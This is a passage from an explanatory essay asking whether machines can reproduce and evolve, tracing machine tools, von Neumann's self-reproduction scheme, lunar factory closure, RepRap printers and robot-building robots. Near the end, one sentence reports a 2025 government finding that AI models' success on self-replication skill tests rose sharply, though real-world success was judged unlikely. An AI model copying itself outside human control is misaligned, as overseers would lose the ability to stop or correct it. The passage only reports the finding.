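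That is plausible, but 15 instruments is a very small sample, and the result depended partly on the researchers' choices. When they gave symbolism three-quarters of the weight, the Novgorod instruments moved from the Baltic group to the Finnic one. Their diagrams also show only similarity, which can have causes other than descent.

Some artefacts fit a family tree better than cornets do. In 2006, Mark Collard, Stephen Shennan and Jamshid Tehrani compared 21 sets of cultural data with 21 biological sets. They scored how well each set fitted its best tree, from 0 for no fit to 1 for a perfect fit, and both kinds averaged about 0.6. Some of the cultural sets came from crafts such as weaving, which people often learn from their mothers, so those features may have passed from parent to child. A high score doesn't rule out borrowing, though, because features that craftsmen borrow together may still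 fit a tree.

Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, so their family tree is tangled too, and a tangled tree doesn't prove that machines are unlike living things. But every bacterium also came from the division of an earlier one, and no cornet was produced by another cornet. The philosopher was right that designs descend with modification, and that researchers can sometimes trace their descent through useless parts and surviving links. However, designs are passed on by makers, who can copy from any instrument they have seen.

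### Machines that made machine parts

Machines would have lines of descent if they could make one another. The best example of this in 1872 was the engineering workshop, which had lathes for turning round parts, planing machines for flat ones, and other machines for drilling, boring and cutting gears. One machine could make only a small share of its own parts, but a set of about a dozen different machines could shape nearly all the parts of another set. People still had to guide the cutting and assemble the parts.

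Most parts of these machines did not descend from earlier parts of the same kind, but screws partly did. A screw-cutting lathe contains a long master screw, which moves the cutting tool along a metal bar while the bar turns. If the master screw's thread is uneven, the thread cut on the bar will be uneven too. An engineer who used the new screw as the master in another lathe would pass the fault on again, so screws had a real but modest form of inheritance.

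Engineers worked hard to keep tools from inheriting the errors of the tools that made them. The London toolmaker Henry Maudslay took great trouble to produce master screws that were more accurate than the ones he started with. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for him, promoted a way of making a flat plate without a flat plate to copy. The workman makes three plates, presses them together in pairs, and scrapes off the high spots until every pair fits. Two plates might fit because one bulges and the other is hollow, but a third plate would have to be hollow to fit the first and bulging to fit the second, so all three pairs can fit only if the plates are flat. The plates get their flatness from this method rather than from an earlier plate.

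The workshops themselves multiplied through their workers. Whitworth, James Nasmyth and Richard Roberts all worked for Maudslay and later ran their own firms, taking his methods with them. Their knowledge mattered as much as their tools, and the mathematician John von Neumann later explained the role of such knowledge in reproduction.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. A thimble press is more complicated than the thimbles it makes, so one might expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. A machine could avoid this by following a complete set of instructions for building itself. But if the instructions have to describe themselves, that description must include another description, and so on without end.

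Von Neumann's solution was to use the same instructions in two ways. Write I(X) for the instructions for building a machine X. The scheme then works as follows:

1. A constructor, A, reads I(X) and builds X out of loose parts.
2. A copier, B, makes a second copy of I(X) without acting on it, as a clerk can copy a letter in a language he cannot read.
3. A controller, C, starts A and then B, puts the new copy of the instructions into the new machine, and releases it.
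4. Call the three together D, so that D = A + B + C, and give D the instructions for building D.
5. A builds a new D, B copies I(D), and C joins them. The result is

D + I(D) → two complete machines, each consisting of D + I(D).

The endless series never starts, because I(D) describes only D. The copier takes care of the instructions themselves.

The scheme also allows evolution. Suppose the copier mistakenly changes the length of one arm in the instructions. If the next machine still works, it will pass the new length on to its offspring. But if its arm gets bent after it is built, its offspring will not inherit the bend, because the instructions have not changed. Living cells follow the same plan, because they use their DNA to make proteins and also copy it for their daughter cells. Von Neumann had worked out the plan before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA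 in 1953.

His machine was a thought experiment, and its task was easy in some respects because it was surrounded by ready-made parts and needed only about eight types.

In this scheme, a Victorian engine was only the product. The men and their machine tools were the constructor. The instructions were in drawings, in the wooden patterns that foundrymen used to make moulds, and above all in the men's heads. Draughtsmen copied the drawings, masters taught apprentices, and a manager decided what to build and when. The engine drove the lathes but held no instructions for making an engine. A rival could take it apart and measure it, but he would then be writing the instructions himself. Taylor and Dorin point out that Čapek's robots are in a similar position, and compare the formula that people keep in a safe to the robots' DNA.

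### How much machines can supply

Engineers measure progress towards self-reproduction by *closure*, the share of a machine's parts, materials or assembly that the machine or the machines it works with can supply. A machine must also obtain its energy and control its own work, and control is usually the hardest to achieve.

NASA sponsored the best-known design study of a self-reproducing machine, held at Santa Clara University in the summer of 1980. Its participants designed a factory, never built, that would land on the moon as a 100-ton seed and build more of itself from lunar soil. Robots would melt soil to pave the site, refine metals with acid, and cast most of the parts from metal or molten rock. The group thought that such a factory might supply 90 to 96% of its own mass. The rest, which the designers called "vitamins", would come from the earth and include electronics.

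Even 96% closure falls well short of true reproduction. Let c be the closure, m the mass of a factory and S the mass that people can send each year. The number of new factories in a year can be no more than

S / ((1 − c)m).

Suppose people can send 40 tons a year from Earth. If c is 0.90, each new 100-ton factory needs 10 of those tons, so the factories can build at most 4 more a year. If c is 0.96, they can build 10. The limit is the same for a thousand factories, even if they could otherwise build a thousand more. Unless closure is complete, the factories can multiply only as fast as people supply the missing parts, whereas bacteria can keep doubling until they run out of food or room.

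The RepRap, a 3D printer that builds plastic objects layer by layer, is the machine that has come closest to reproducing in ordinary workshops. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005, and in 2008 one of the printers made the plastic parts for another. The RepRap could make roughly half its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. A later design called Snappy could print about 73% of itself by volume. These figures overstate how close the printers come to reproducing themselves, because the parts they cannot make include the motors and electronics, without which the plastic parts are useless. People also have to buy the missing parts, assemble the machine and choose the file to print.

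In 2011 Bowyer's team estimated that people had made about 4,500 of the printers in two and a half years. Owners changed, shared and copied from one another's design files, so the designs descended with modification and mixed, much as cornet designs did. Most desktop printers on sale now, however, come from ordinary factories, which can mould plastic parts in bulk far more cheaply than a printer can print them. The philosopher expected competition to make machines breed better, but buyers chose better printers and did not much care whether a printer could make another.

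Other machines have assembled parts but not made them. In 2005 Hod Lipson and his colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a tower of four robotic cubes that built a second tower in about two and a half minutes. People had made the cubes, each with its own motor and processor, and kept placing new ones where the tower could reach them. In 2025 Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, reported rod-shaped robots that join together with magnets. A pyramid of these rods picked up another rod and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. People had made the added rod too, and it enlarged the pyramid without producing a second one.

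Industry has automated more of the work than these experiments have. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots since 2001, and they have reportedly worked unattended for up to 30 days. In 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory where its humanoid robots would help assemble other humanoid robots. In both cases people design the robots and other firms supply many of the parts. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a group of machines that makes all its own parts from raw materials and assembles them without human help.

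Software is much easier to copy than a machine. The UK AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that AI models' success rate on its tests of skills needed for self-replication rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. However, it thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

### Was there a stride?

Machines have taken the "stride" towards true reproduction that the philosopher forecast, but only in how they handle instructions. In 1872 a skilled man had to guide most cuts on a lathe. Now a computer file can guide the tool, and another computer can copy the file exactly, so machines can do much of the reading and copying that von Neumann described. People still write most of the design and decide what to make.

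Machine tools may have become less able to make one another's parts. A Victorian set could shape nearly all the parts of another set, but a modern set with computer controls cannot make the chips that control it. The machines that print the most advanced chips each have more than 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries. The reproductive system of machines has become far more complicated, not simpler as the philosopher expected.

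He could reply that his argument was never about a single workshop, because he thought of the engine as a city or society. For all the world's machines taken together, the best measure is how much human work goes into each new machine. That amount has fallen enormously since 1872, which supports him, but it has not reached zero for any machine yet built. Even FANUC's robots can work alone for only about a month. People still dig most of the ore, repair the machines that break, and pay for the whole system because they want what it produces.
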